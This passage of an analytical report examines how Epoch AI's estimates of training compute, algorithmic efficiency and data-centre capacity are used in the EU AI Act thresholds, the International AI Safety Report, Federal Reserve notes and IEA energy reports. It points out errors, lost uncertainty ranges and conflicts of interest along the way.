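The American threshold has borderline cases too. Epoch AI has published two figures for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so whether a Californian official considers the model above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ could depend on which figure they use.

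### How fast the count grows

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above various levels of training compute. It first estimates the largest training run of each year from spending on hardware, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below that of the largest roughly as it has been since 2010, adjusting for how many models it expects to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, it samples models from that distribution and counts those above each threshold.

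The range around its central projection comes from two other scenarios. In the conservative one, spending levels off once the clusters already under construction are finished. In the aggressive one, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a different forecasting model but takes most of its data from Epoch AI's data on notable models. Erben and colleagues also based a projection on Epoch AI's data. Any errors in that data would therefore affect all of these forecasts.

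| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Erben and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |

The last range is too wide to guide hiring. The Commission's 36 staff could probably handle 25 models, but 2,007 models would be about 56 per person.

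Epoch AI tested its method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models across four high thresholds, and by 8.5 when the method was fitted only to data up to 2019. The method is accurate enough to show that the numbers will grow quickly, but an error of five is large at the highest thresholds, where only a few models appear each year.

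The projections also become too low once a threshold falls far behind the frontier, because a smaller share of the models above it are notable. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, of which 156 were notable. An earlier Epoch AI tally had found 81 models above that level. If the same happens at 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission could have to deal with several times as many models as Epoch AI projects.

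### Did Epoch AI's data set the thresholds?

The best evidence that the database influenced the thresholds is Heim's statement to Henshall that it had been invaluable to policymakers working on them. Such informal influence is plausible and would leave few traces, but there is little support for it in the official documents.

The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, introduce the compute threshold without giving a source for the number. The Commission's impact assessment could not have justified the number either, because it accompanied the original proposal in 2021, before Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models.

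The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, cites "Epoch AI, 2024" only for the cost of training a model at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which it puts at tens of millions of euros. The citation comes just after the threshold, so readers could easily mistake it for the threshold's source. The cited work is too recent to have influenced the number, because negotiators reached agreement on the Act in December 2023. The cost is also uncertain, since Erben and colleagues, using a different source, equate 10²⁵ FLOP with about $7 million.

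An annex to the Commission's 2025 guidelines covers how to estimate training compute. It credits the standard formula to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues and does not cite Epoch AI. The annex also explains the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission calculated the training compute of eight unnamed models, most with one to four billion parameters, and got results from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

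Erben and colleagues write only that the EU "likely" chose 10²⁵ FLOP to capture the most advanced models of the time. Sevilla and Heim would have been well placed to know if the EU had based the threshold on Epoch AI's data. The threshold fits those data, since GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was one of the few models above it when negotiators agreed on the Act. But the leaked details behind that estimate were public, so anyone could have done the same calculation.

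In the United States, Executive Order 14110 gives no source for its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 uses the same figure. The first model above that level in Epoch AI's data is Grok-3, from February 2025, so Biden's officials probably had future models in mind when they wrote the order in 2023.

Epoch AI's role after the Act was agreed is much better documented. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts, which produced six studies, including the one by Erben and colleagues. The pool also commented on the Commission's guidelines, and the Joint Research Centre (2025) expected the studies to inform how the EU applies the Act. The EU AI Office, which enforces these rules, is also a consulting client of Epoch AI.

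The Commission did not take all of the advice. Erben and colleagues argue that generating synthetic data should be treated as separate from training, but the Commission counts it toward training compute unless the data are public.

### Better algorithms and a fixed line

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold captures more models that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. The case for lowering it is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

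Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithms become between 1.8 and 5.3 times more efficient each year. At the slower rate, matching a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026. At the faster rate, it would take about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the level at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were a poor way to regulate AI, partly because smaller models often outperform larger ones. In reply, Erben and colleagues propose using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, rather than to track a fixed level of capability, and relying on the Commission to designate dangerous smaller models individually. They also expect some capabilities to become less risky as society adapts to them. They therefore recommend raising the EU threshold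 to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year.

Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations, and the study carries a notice that it does not represent the views of the authors' employers. An official who sees the director's name on the study may not distinguish its views from Epoch AI's.

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might have captured too few models at first. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above that level, though some of the eight models without estimates may also exceed it.

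Post-training is a bigger problem for the proposal. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with post-training that used little compute, but they saw no sign of this happening. In September 2025, the month before the study came out, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 would have been under 10²⁶ FLOP when it was OpenAI's leading model. The Commission could still have designated it, but its small staff would have had to justify the decision based on the model's capabilities.

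Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU would not have to keep revising the number, but the compute figure for the largest known run is often an outside estimate, so an error by Epoch AI could change which developers have legal duties. Developers could also influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run.

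## What the International AI Safety Report takes from Epoch AI

The official documents on compute thresholds hardly cite Epoch AI, but the International AI Safety Report has at least 25 references to its work, most of them in a single section on how capable AI may become by 2030. The report usually reproduces Epoch AI's central estimates correctly but often leaves out the uncertainty. It also gives two figures for the growth of training compute by 2030, 125-fold and 3,000-fold, without explaining the difference.

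World leaders mandated the International AI Safety Report series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The British government published the second edition in February 2026 (DSIT 2026/001). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with advice from a panel nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

### Twenty-five references

Twenty of the 25 Epoch AI references first appear in "Capabilities by 2030", the last section of the opening chapter. That section introduces 89 references, so Epoch AI accounts for more than a fifth of them. OpenAI, the next largest source, has about six. Of the other five Epoch AI references, three are in the explanation of how developers build AI systems, one is in the section on current capabilities, and one is in the section on biological and chemical risks. Epoch AI also supplied the data for three of the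 opening chapter's five data charts, which cover benchmark scores, training compute and company revenue.

Four of the 25 references to Epoch AI's work name only the researchers, so a search of the reference list for "Epoch AI" will miss them. Two of the four are versions of the same paper, a forecast of when developers will run out of text.

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside a reference if an AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. Epoch AI is a nonprofit, so its work has no asterisk. That includes FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, which OpenAI paid for. The rule is clear and the writers applied it correctly, but it covers only who produced a source, not who funded it. They also don't mention OpenAI's funding when they describe FrontierMath.

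### What the writers kept and what they lost

| Claim in the Safety Report | Epoch AI's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models grows about 5x a year | 5x for frontier language models (4–6x), or 4–5x for frontier models in general | No interval |
| The largest training runs have "likely" passed 10²⁶ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 | Keeps the hedge but not the size |
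| Algorithms become 2–6x more efficient each year | About 3x (1.8–5.3x) | Wider range, often without the central estimate |
| Training datasets grow 2.5x a year | 2.4x (1.9–3.0x) | No interval |
| The public internet has about 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text | 3 × 10¹⁴ usable tokens (10¹⁴–10¹⁵) | Matches an estimate that Epoch AI has replaced |
| Research and development takes up most of AI companies' compute | Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments | Extends one company's figure to the industry |

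The International AI Safety Report gives a single figure, "roughly 3,000", for the multiplication of compute over five years, with no range for the growth rate. The range matters because growth compounds. Over five years, 4x a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, 5x by about 3,100 and 6x by about 7,800. The report cites two Epoch AI sources for the growth rate, and 5x is the middle of one source's range but the top of the other's.

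The International AI Safety Report charts training compute from 2012 to 2025 using Epoch AI's model database. The chart's caption doesn't show how many of the recent figures are outside estimates, but the report warns in an earlier section that the public knows little about how developers build most of the leading models.

The revenue chart's caption keeps the most important caveat by calling the figures estimates. They are also annualised, which usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, the result can be far more than it earned in the past year. The International AI Safety Report cites the chart when discussing whether investment in AI will pay off, but revenue alone can't settle that because it leaves out costs. According to Epoch AI, AI companies' combined annual revenues reached tens of billions of dollars in 2025. OpenAI alone had announced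 plans to spend $500 billion on computing infrastructure.

As with its claim about research compute, the International AI Safety Report presents a finding about one company as a fact about many when it states that frontier training runs already cost about $500 million. It cites Epoch AI's general page on trends and an article about Grok 4. Grok 4 was the largest known run of its time, so its cost is a poor guide to what other developers spend.

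### Four descriptions of one efficiency estimate

The estimate for algorithms comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and eight co-authors. At 3x a year, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every seven and a half months. Epoch AI's range corresponds to halving times of five to 14 months.

The International AI Safety Report describes this finding in four places. The most accurate description, in a passage on challenges for policymakers, says the evidence suggests about 3x a year but can't rule out anything from 2x to 6x. The summary at the start of the section, which busy officials are most likely to read, projects that training methods will become two to six times more efficient each year. This turns uncertainty about the past rate into a forecast and leaves out the most likely value.

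In a third place, the International AI Safety Report calls the improvement a "performance gain" of 2–6x a year. This is a different quantity, because needing a third of the compute makes a model cheaper, not three times as good.

The passage for policymakers also contains an arithmetic mistake. According to the passage, if progress continues at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. At 6x a year, the reduction would pass 100-fold in under three years and reach almost 8,000-fold in five. Even 2x a year, the lowest rate in the range, gives a 32-fold reduction in five years. The published 10 to 100 times is therefore close to the lower bound. A regulator who took it as the worst case would greatly underestimate how quickly small developers could reach today's frontier with compute far below any legal threshold.

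The estimate is also old for this purpose. The paper predates reasoning models, so it can't include the savings from newer post-training methods.

### A stock of text that Epoch AI had already revised

The International AI Safety Report's growth rate for training datasets is close to Epoch AI's, but its estimate of how much text exists is much lower. The report says that the public internet has about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that training sets are approaching this limit. It cites the 2024 version of Epoch AI's data forecast, but 10 trillion is roughly the estimate from the 2022 version, which the 2024 version raised thirtyfold. The training sets of Llama 3 and Qwen3 had also passed 10 trillion tokens well before the report came out.

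This mistake makes data look much scarcer than Epoch AI thinks it is. It also fits badly with the summary of the same section, where the International AI Safety Report says that data need not limit growth before 2030. The report partly reconciles the two by pointing to synthetic data and other media. Video, for example, could add 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, though the report cautions that one frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph of text.

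### 125-fold or 3,000-fold

The summary at the start of "Capabilities by 2030" says that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. A page later, the main text says that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. Both numbers are powers of the same growth rate:

5 × 5 × 5 = 125

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125

The larger figure therefore covers five years of growth, and the smaller one covers three. Bengio and colleagues count the 3,000-fold increase from "today". They used evidence published before December 2025, and five years from then is the end of 2030, so the figure fits that baseline.

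The International AI Safety Report gives no baseline for the 125-fold figure. At 5x a year, growth from late 2025 would reach 125-fold in late 2028. Reaching it at the start of 2030 would require a baseline at the start of 2027, almost a year after the report came out. The report may instead assume slower growth, about 3.3x a year from the start of 2026 to the start of 2030, but the section doesn't mention such a rate. Since three years at 5x gives exactly 125, the simplest explanation is that somebody calculated the figure from a different starting date and nobody reconciled the two.

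A third figure appears in the technical notes at the end of the section. There the writers say that current growth rates imply 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2030, and that chip production could support 100,000 times. With Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP), all four figures can go on one scale:

| Figure in the Safety Report | Starting point | Largest training run in 2030 |
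|---|---|---|
| 125-fold growth | Grok 4 (assumed) | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 10,000-fold growth | GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 3,000-fold growth | Grok 4 (assumed) | 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 100,000-fold growth, which chip production could support | GPT-4 | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

The 10,000-fold figure comes from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the start of 2030, that is growth of about 3.9x a year, consistent with the lower end of Epoch AI's 4–5x range. Measured from Grok 4, the increase would be about 420-fold, which is not close to either of the two prominent figures.

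The argument about limits depends on which projection is used. Under the 10,000-fold projection, chip production could support a run ten times as large as the trend requires, but under the 3,000-fold projection it could support one only about 40% larger, a margin well within the error of either estimate.

The choice of projection also matters for data. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use all the public text. The 125-fold projection goes only slightly past that point, while the 3,000-fold projection would, by the square-root rule, require about five and a half times as much text as exists. The claim that data puts no hard limit on compute growth is therefore much easier to defend for the 125-fold projection, which is the one the claim is about.

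### The case that nothing will stop growth before 2030

Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that compute could grow "without hitting hard limits in energy, chips, or data". They are more cautious in their technical notes, where they say that energy will "likely" not prevent growth and that chip production is "unlikely" to, provided that investment continues. They add that nobody knows whether investment will continue, and that this is a major reason why AI's future capabilities are uncertain.

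The evidence on energy leaves less margin than the summary suggests. Based on Epoch AI's work, the International AI Safety Report expects the largest training run of 2030 to need between 4 and 16 gigawatts of power. It argues that new American power plants, and links between data centres in different regions, could probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts. That covers the lower half of the range but not a 16-gigawatt run, and even a 10-gigawatt run might depend on splitting the work between distant sites.

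The International AI Safety Report cites Epoch AI's estimate that a single company could own between 10% and 40% of the world's data centre AI chips at any one time. It argues, in part, that a leading developer can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the existing supply. This could work for one or two companies, but developers can't all increase their shares at once.

Epoch AI is the source for nearly every step of this argument. The references to other organisations support side points, such as how AI's total electricity use compares with that of Austria or Finland. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, examines the same question and concludes that the potential bottlenecks are all likely to be surmountable. It is a useful update, but it is not independent confirmation because it also comes from Epoch AI.

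The International AI Safety Report uses Epoch AI's work both to support the case for rapid growth and to present reasons for doubting it. It reprints four OECD scenarios for 2030, and their text cites the 2024 scaling analysis both for bottlenecks that could slow progress and for the possibility of continued growth. The report also cites Epoch AI researchers who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development, including Ege Erdil, whose article argues for timelines of several decades. It concludes overall that experts have little consensus on which path is most likely. Governments that read only the summary will get a less cautious view than the full section gives.

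### Writers, reviewers and sources

Several people connected to Epoch AI helped to write or review the Safety Report:

| Person | Role in the Safety Report | Connection to Epoch AI | Affiliation in the list of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho | Writing group | Researcher | Epoch AI |
| Tom Davidson | Writing group | Board member as of January 2026 | Forethought, a research organisation |
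| Jaime Sevilla | Informal reviewer | Director and board member | None given |
| Jean-Stanislas Denain | Informal reviewer | Co-author of two of the cited works | None given |

Nine of the 25 references have at least one of these four as an author. Ho is an author of five and Sevilla of seven. The list of contributors shows Ho's connection to Epoch AI, but a reader would have to look up Epoch AI's board to discover Davidson's. The list gives no affiliations for informal reviewers, so it doesn't show Sevilla's role at Epoch AI either.

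Other contributors to the Safety Report were users or clients of Epoch AI. Epoch AI's impact report for 2025 includes praise from two of the Safety Report's writers, Philip Fox and Rishi Bommasani, and from two informal reviewers, Markus Anderljung and Eli Lifland. Nestor Maslej, a core writer, was the lead author of the 2025 AI Index, and the AI Index commissioned work from Epoch AI that year. Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped run the Safety Report's secretariat, was a consulting client.

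Writing about trends in compute without these people would be hard, because few others work on the subject. Ho led the study of algorithmic efficiency and is an obvious person to explain it. The list of contributors doesn't say who wrote which section, and there is no sign that anyone used their position to promote Epoch AI's work. But a reviewer who helped to produce an estimate is unlikely to question its basis.

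In the formal review, outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel of national nominees, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations commented on a full draft. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the project, had final responsibility. The senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did. These reviewers were well placed to challenge a one-sided interpretation.

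It seems to have been worse at checking numbers. The two growth figures, the outdated estimate of the stock of text and the mistaken upper bound for efficiency were all left uncorrected, even though Ho and Sevilla co-wrote both the data forecast and the efficiency study. At least one reference is also clearly wrong, since one of the three sources cited for shortages of chip components is a paper about sign-language datasets.

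The International AI Safety Report lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among its industry reviewers, but not xAI, which trained Grok 4. The reviewing companies could have checked some of the estimates in the draft against their own records. But correcting an estimate of their training compute would have meant revealing something they prefer to keep secret, so the absence of a correction is weak evidence that a figure is right.

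Ho was also an author of the first edition, published in January 2025, as was Tamay Besiroglu, another of Epoch AI's founders. That edition had a wider scope, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues judge that events since then have largely matched the rapid progress it outlined. They point to data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars as a sign that developers remain committed to increasing compute. These investments show what companies intend, but they don't confirm Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training compute is growing.

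The second edition of the International AI Safety Report narrows its scope to risks from the most advanced AI, partly to complement a separate United Nations scientific panel on AI. If that panel also takes its compute figures from Epoch AI, governments will have two international assessments that depend on the same measurements.

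## The Federal Reserve, the International Energy Agency and paid advice to governments

The US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency (IEA) used Epoch AI's data in at least five publications between April 2025 and July 2026. They often stated the data's limits, and their main conclusions would hold even if the data contained large errors. Epoch AI has also advised the British government and the EU AI Office for a fee, and briefed members of the US Congress. Very little of that advice is public, so outsiders can't check it as they can a published report.

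### The Federal Reserve's country shares

*The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) compares the United States with other rich countries and China on infrastructure, investment and the use of AI. It appeared in FEDS Notes, a series in which Federal Reserve staff offer their own views, so it is not an official position. Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters supplied half of one chart, which shows the capacity of each country's AI supercomputers since 2014. Haag accessed the list on 25 August 2025, and Epoch AI has since retired it.

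In the main text, Haag writes that the United States controls an estimated 74% of global high-end AI compute, China 14% and the European Union 4.8%. According to a note below the chart, the data cover only 10–20% of the world's total. The percentages are therefore shares of the clusters that Epoch AI had found, although Haag presents them as shares of the global total. In an appendix on China, Haag calls key indicators of the country's position, including its high-end compute, "unreliable". China hides much of its capacity, and smuggled chips may lead outsiders to underestimate it.

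The full article includes all these caveats, but they are easily lost when others repeat the number. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, has a chart that gives the United States 75% of global frontier AI compute and China 15%. The source line credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve and calls the figures estimates, but it doesn't mention that they describe a small sample.

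The Federal Reserve also publishes the numbers behind its charts. In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (Federal Reserve, 2025), the country totals for July 2025 come to 64% for the United States and 21% for China, rather than 74% and 14%. Neither page explains the difference. The United States is far ahead in both versions, but China's share is 50% larger in the accessible data.

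Haag's overall conclusion that American strengths in the foundations of AI remain durable doesn't depend on Epoch AI's data. The United States has about 100 servers per thousand people, compared with about 15 in China, and leads by a wide margin on an index of cloud capacity and on planned investment in data centres. Haag took all of these figures from other organisations.

The main alternative for measuring compute is Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. In its November 2023 list, American capacity is 5.6 times that of Japan, the closest country in the G7 group of rich democracies, but in Epoch AI's data for the same month it is 34 times that of Italy, the closest of the G7 countries that the table lists separately. Top500 relies on owners to report their machines, so it probably misses many of the clusters that companies build for AI, and China stopped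 reporting to it in 2023. Epoch AI's list was therefore probably the better choice for comparing the United States with China, even though it lacks most of the world's clusters.

### Would the missing clusters change the ranking?

A country's true capacity depends on how much of it Epoch AI found:

true capacity = capacity found ÷ share found

In the Federal Reserve's table for July 2025, the United States has 1.12 × 10²¹ operations per second and China has 3.59 × 10²⁰, a ratio of 3.1. If Epoch AI found the same share of each country's capacity, that ratio is right however small the share was. China would have more capacity than the United States only if the share Epoch AI found of American capacity was more than 3.1 times the share it found of Chinese capacity.

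Suppose that Epoch AI found 15% of the world's capacity, the middle of its range, and the same share of capacity in every country other than the United States and China. The United States and China would then have equal capacity only if Epoch AI had found about 23% of American capacity and 7% of Chinese capacity. It probably did find a smaller share in China, because Chinese owners are more secretive. But its newer data from customs records suggest a wider American lead. The United States therefore still ranks ahead of China unless smuggling and unreported production in China are far larger than anyone has shown.

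The size of the lead is much less certain. The American total is 3.1 times China's in the table, 5.3 times in Haag's text and about seven times in the customs records. An official deciding whether export controls are working would care more about that difference than about which country is first.

The order of the smaller countries is not safe at all. The same table gives these totals, in units of 10¹⁸ operations per second:

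| Country | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.6 | 25.9 |
| Japan | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| France | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Italy | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| United Kingdom | 2.5 | 7.9 |

Germany went from fourth to first in June, when its total rose tenfold. The increase is equivalent to roughly 24,000 H100s, so a single large machine could account for it. In July, Germany led Japan by the equivalent of only about 6,000 H100s. If Epoch AI missed one Japanese cluster of that size, Japan should be first. Epoch AI could easily have missed one, since its list leaves out at least 80% of the world's capacity.

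This instability matters for the KIRA Center's report on Germany's compute strategy, which used the same database. Germany had about 0.15% of the capacity in the Federal Reserve's table in May 2025 and about 1.5% in June. A German policymaker could have heard that the country was far behind Italy or that it led every other European country in the table, depending on which month's data the researchers used. Either statement would have described the list correctly but would not have been good evidence about Germany, because the German sample is so small that one site can change the result.

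### Two later notes from the Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve staff used the cluster list again in February 2026, in a note on how the AI boom affects world trade. The opening chart, on existing and planned computing capacity, uses Epoch AI's data, and the other charts use trade statistics. The notes to *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (Federal Reserve, 2026) repeat that the list covers 10–20% of the world's capacity. They also describe the Chinese figures as lower bounds, a caveat that the main text of the October article does not state as clearly.

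The list can change quickly. In the February data, the United States has 1,401 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for July 2025, up from 1,120 × 10¹⁸ for the same month in the October table. Epoch AI probably added a large American site, or moved the opening date of one earlier, between the two downloads. The increase is slightly larger than the October total for all countries other than the United States and China combined. It raises the American total from 3.1 to 3.9 times the Chinese total, which is unchanged for that month.

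The chart of planned capacity needs more caution. If companies build everything in the list, American capacity will grow 29-fold between July 2025 and the end of 2030. Capacity outside the United States, China and the EU will grow about 160-fold and reach almost four-fifths of the American total. But the list includes announced projects, which companies often delay or cancel. The staff also counted many of the planned clusters with no opening date in the 2030 total. They left China out because they had too little information about its plans, so the chart cannot show which country will have the most compute in 2030.

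A July note by the Federal Reserve (2026) used a different dataset, Epoch AI's list of AI chips, to chart the cost of leading GPUs relative to their speed and memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory). The chart supports a claim that the cost of GPUs, an important part of the cost of running AI models, has fallen steeply.

Incomplete coverage matters much less for this claim, because estimating a trend in chip prices requires only a fair sample of the leading chips, and much of the information comes from the makers' own datasheets. However, the chart orders chips by release date, so it can't show whether a chip's price rose afterwards. The note also cautions that GPUs are only one input and that memory is another.

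### Electricity for training

The IEA advises 32 member governments on energy. *Energy and AI* (IEA, 2025), published in April 2025, uses Epoch AI's data in four charts, all in the opening chapter. Two compare AI models' benchmark scores with human performance or show how the scores have risen. A third shows that the cost of GPU computing has fallen by more than 99% since 2006 and that the training compute of leading models has increased about 350,000-fold since 2014.

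A 350,000-fold increase over ten years is about 3.6x a year, below Epoch AI's own estimate of 4–5x. The IEA probably compared models from the first and last years, while Epoch AI fits a line through all the years. Growth of 4.5x a year for ten years would be about 3.4 million-fold, ten times the published figure. Nothing else in the IEA's report depends on the exact number.

The fourth chart is more ambitious. It estimates how much electricity developers have used to train large AI models since 2020, a quantity that no company reports in full. The IEA explains the method with GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on about 25,000 GPUs with a combined power rating of around 10 megawatts (MW):

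10 MW × 2.03 × 1.09 ≈ 22 MW

22 MW × 84% × 14 weeks ≈ 43 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

The factor of 2.03 adds the other equipment in the servers, and 1.09 adds cooling and other overheads. Both come from Epoch AI's documentation. The 84% reflects that servers don't run at full power all the time. The IEA's published result is 42.4 GWh, and the small difference is due to rounding.

The IEA then applied this approach to all 283 models that Epoch AI listed above 10²³ FLOP on 24 March 2025. For models with known power and training time, it calculated electricity use directly. It used these results to fit a relationship between training compute and electricity, and applied that relationship to models for which Epoch AI had only a compute figure. The remaining models had neither, so the IEA gave each the average estimate for the others.

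The total is about 1,700 GWh, or roughly 0.1% of the electricity that data centres used over the period. The IEA offers this total as an order of magnitude "in the absence of better data" and marks in the chart which parts it measured least directly.

Some of the errors probably make the total too low. Developers that disclose nothing tend to have the largest models, so an average value for those models is likely to be too low. The method also leaves out experiments, which can take more compute than final training runs. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would be only about 1% of data centres' electricity use, so the conclusion that final training runs took a very small share up to early 2025 is sound.

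The same figure leaves out experiments and inference, so it does not measure AI's share of data centre electricity. It is also an average over years when models were much smaller. The largest model in the dataset used about 310 GWh, 18% of the total for all 283 models.

### The forecast that doesn't use Epoch AI

Governments planning power stations and grids are more likely to use the IEA's forecast of total demand. In its 2026 follow-up report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA bases this forecast on server shipment figures from Omdia, a commercial research firm, so the forecast would hardly change if Epoch AI's figures turned out to be badly wrong.

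Epoch AI's data are a secondary source in the follow-up. The IEA uses the cluster list to show that the very large data centres planned in the Middle East would have about ten times the region's existing capacity. It warns that most of these projects are at an early stage and that cancelling just one could transform the outlook. It also uses the chip data to estimate that leading AI chips do 30–40% more work per unit of energy each year. A passage on better algorithms cites the 2024 paper led by Anson Ho.

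The IEA has also started its own satellite tracking of AI data centres. The online summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months. That is growth of at least 2.1x a year. If the IEA means power capacity, and chips get 30–40% more efficient each year, compute at these sites grew by at least 2.7–2.9x a year. This minimum falls between Epoch AI's two growth rates for the whole industry, 2.5x and 3.3x.

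The comparison is only a partial check because the efficiency figure comes from Epoch AI, new chips are more efficient than the average chip in use, and the most advanced sites may grow faster than the rest. Satellite tracking by an international agency is still important, because governments would no longer have to rely on one small nonprofit and a few commercial firms for this information. The two trackers would be more useful if the IEA published its estimates site by site, so that analysts could compare them with Epoch AI's.

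### What officials hear in private

Epoch AI's direct work for governments leaves far less evidence. The institute discloses the names of its clients and a few words about each project:

| Client or audience | Work | Year | What Epoch AI's disclosures contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Paid consultations | 2024–2025 | Client and dates |
| UK AI Security Institute | Paid consultation | 2025 | Client and year |
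| EU AI Office | Paid technical consultations | 2025 and 2026 | Client and years |
| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Commissioned analysis of GPU generations | 2025 | Client, year and subject, with the analysis in a public format |
| Members of the US Congress and their staff | Unpaid briefings | 2025 | The audience, and the event for the members' briefing |
| UK AI directorate | Unpaid briefing | 2025 | The audience |

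The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the two entries may partly describe the same work. Epoch AI doesn't say what any of these clients paid. It may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000, so a short consultation for a government agency might not appear on the list.

ARIA, which funds high-risk research, commissioned a Data Insight on chip generations from Epoch AI. Data Insights are short analyses built around one chart, which Epoch AI describes as accessible and citable. A government paid for the work, but other governments, companies and critics can use it and check it for mistakes. Chip generations are also a safe subject for this arrangement, because the client doesn't have to reveal what it is investigating.

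The consultations for the EU AI Office matter more because the office is a regulator. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* page lists the office as a current or former client, alongside two investment firms. The listing appears under a service that answers clients' questions within 24 hours for a retainer, but the page doesn't specify whether the office bought that service.

Suppose an official at the AI Office asked Epoch AI whether a certain model had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could look up Epoch AI's public estimate, see whether it came from chip counts or benchmark scores, and point out a wrong assumption, but it couldn't do the same with a private reply. A bad private estimate couldn't settle the matter by itself, but it could influence which developers the office questions. A developer that the office overlooked because of a low estimate would have no reason to complain.

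There are good reasons to keep some of this work confidential. A regulator that published its questions would warn developers about what it suspected, and officials may ask better questions if they aren't worried about looking ignorant. Epoch AI seeks full editorial independence only over "publishable outputs", which excludes advice that nobody intends to publish. Its rule against policy recommendations does apply to private work, but outsiders can't check whether staff follow it there.

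Private clients can also affect the public data. Epoch AI prefers to work with organisations that make important decisions about AI, especially governments, partly because they give useful feedback on what to study next. Their feedback could well make the datasets more useful to officials, but it also means that some of the institute's priorities may come from conversations other users don't know about.

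Epoch AI discloses that it gave congressional briefings and took part in the first meeting of Britain's AI Energy Council, which brings together the government and the energy and technology industries. It does not disclose which figures its staff presented on these occasions or how they described the uncertainty. Most of the figures probably came from the public datasets it is known for, but a politician may remember "five times a year" and forget the range around it.

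Readers can find the mistakes in the International AI Safety Report because the report is published. If Epoch AI's staff made a similar mistake in a briefing, or a member of Congress misunderstood a correct number, probably nobody would notice. Epoch AI could reduce this risk by publishing its slides from the unpaid briefings, which would not reveal any confidential questions. For paid consultations, the client could publish the figures and their ranges once it had made its decision. Journalists could also request the documents under British and EU transparency laws, though both allow officials to withhold sensitive material.

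## How OpenAI came to pay for the FrontierMath benchmark

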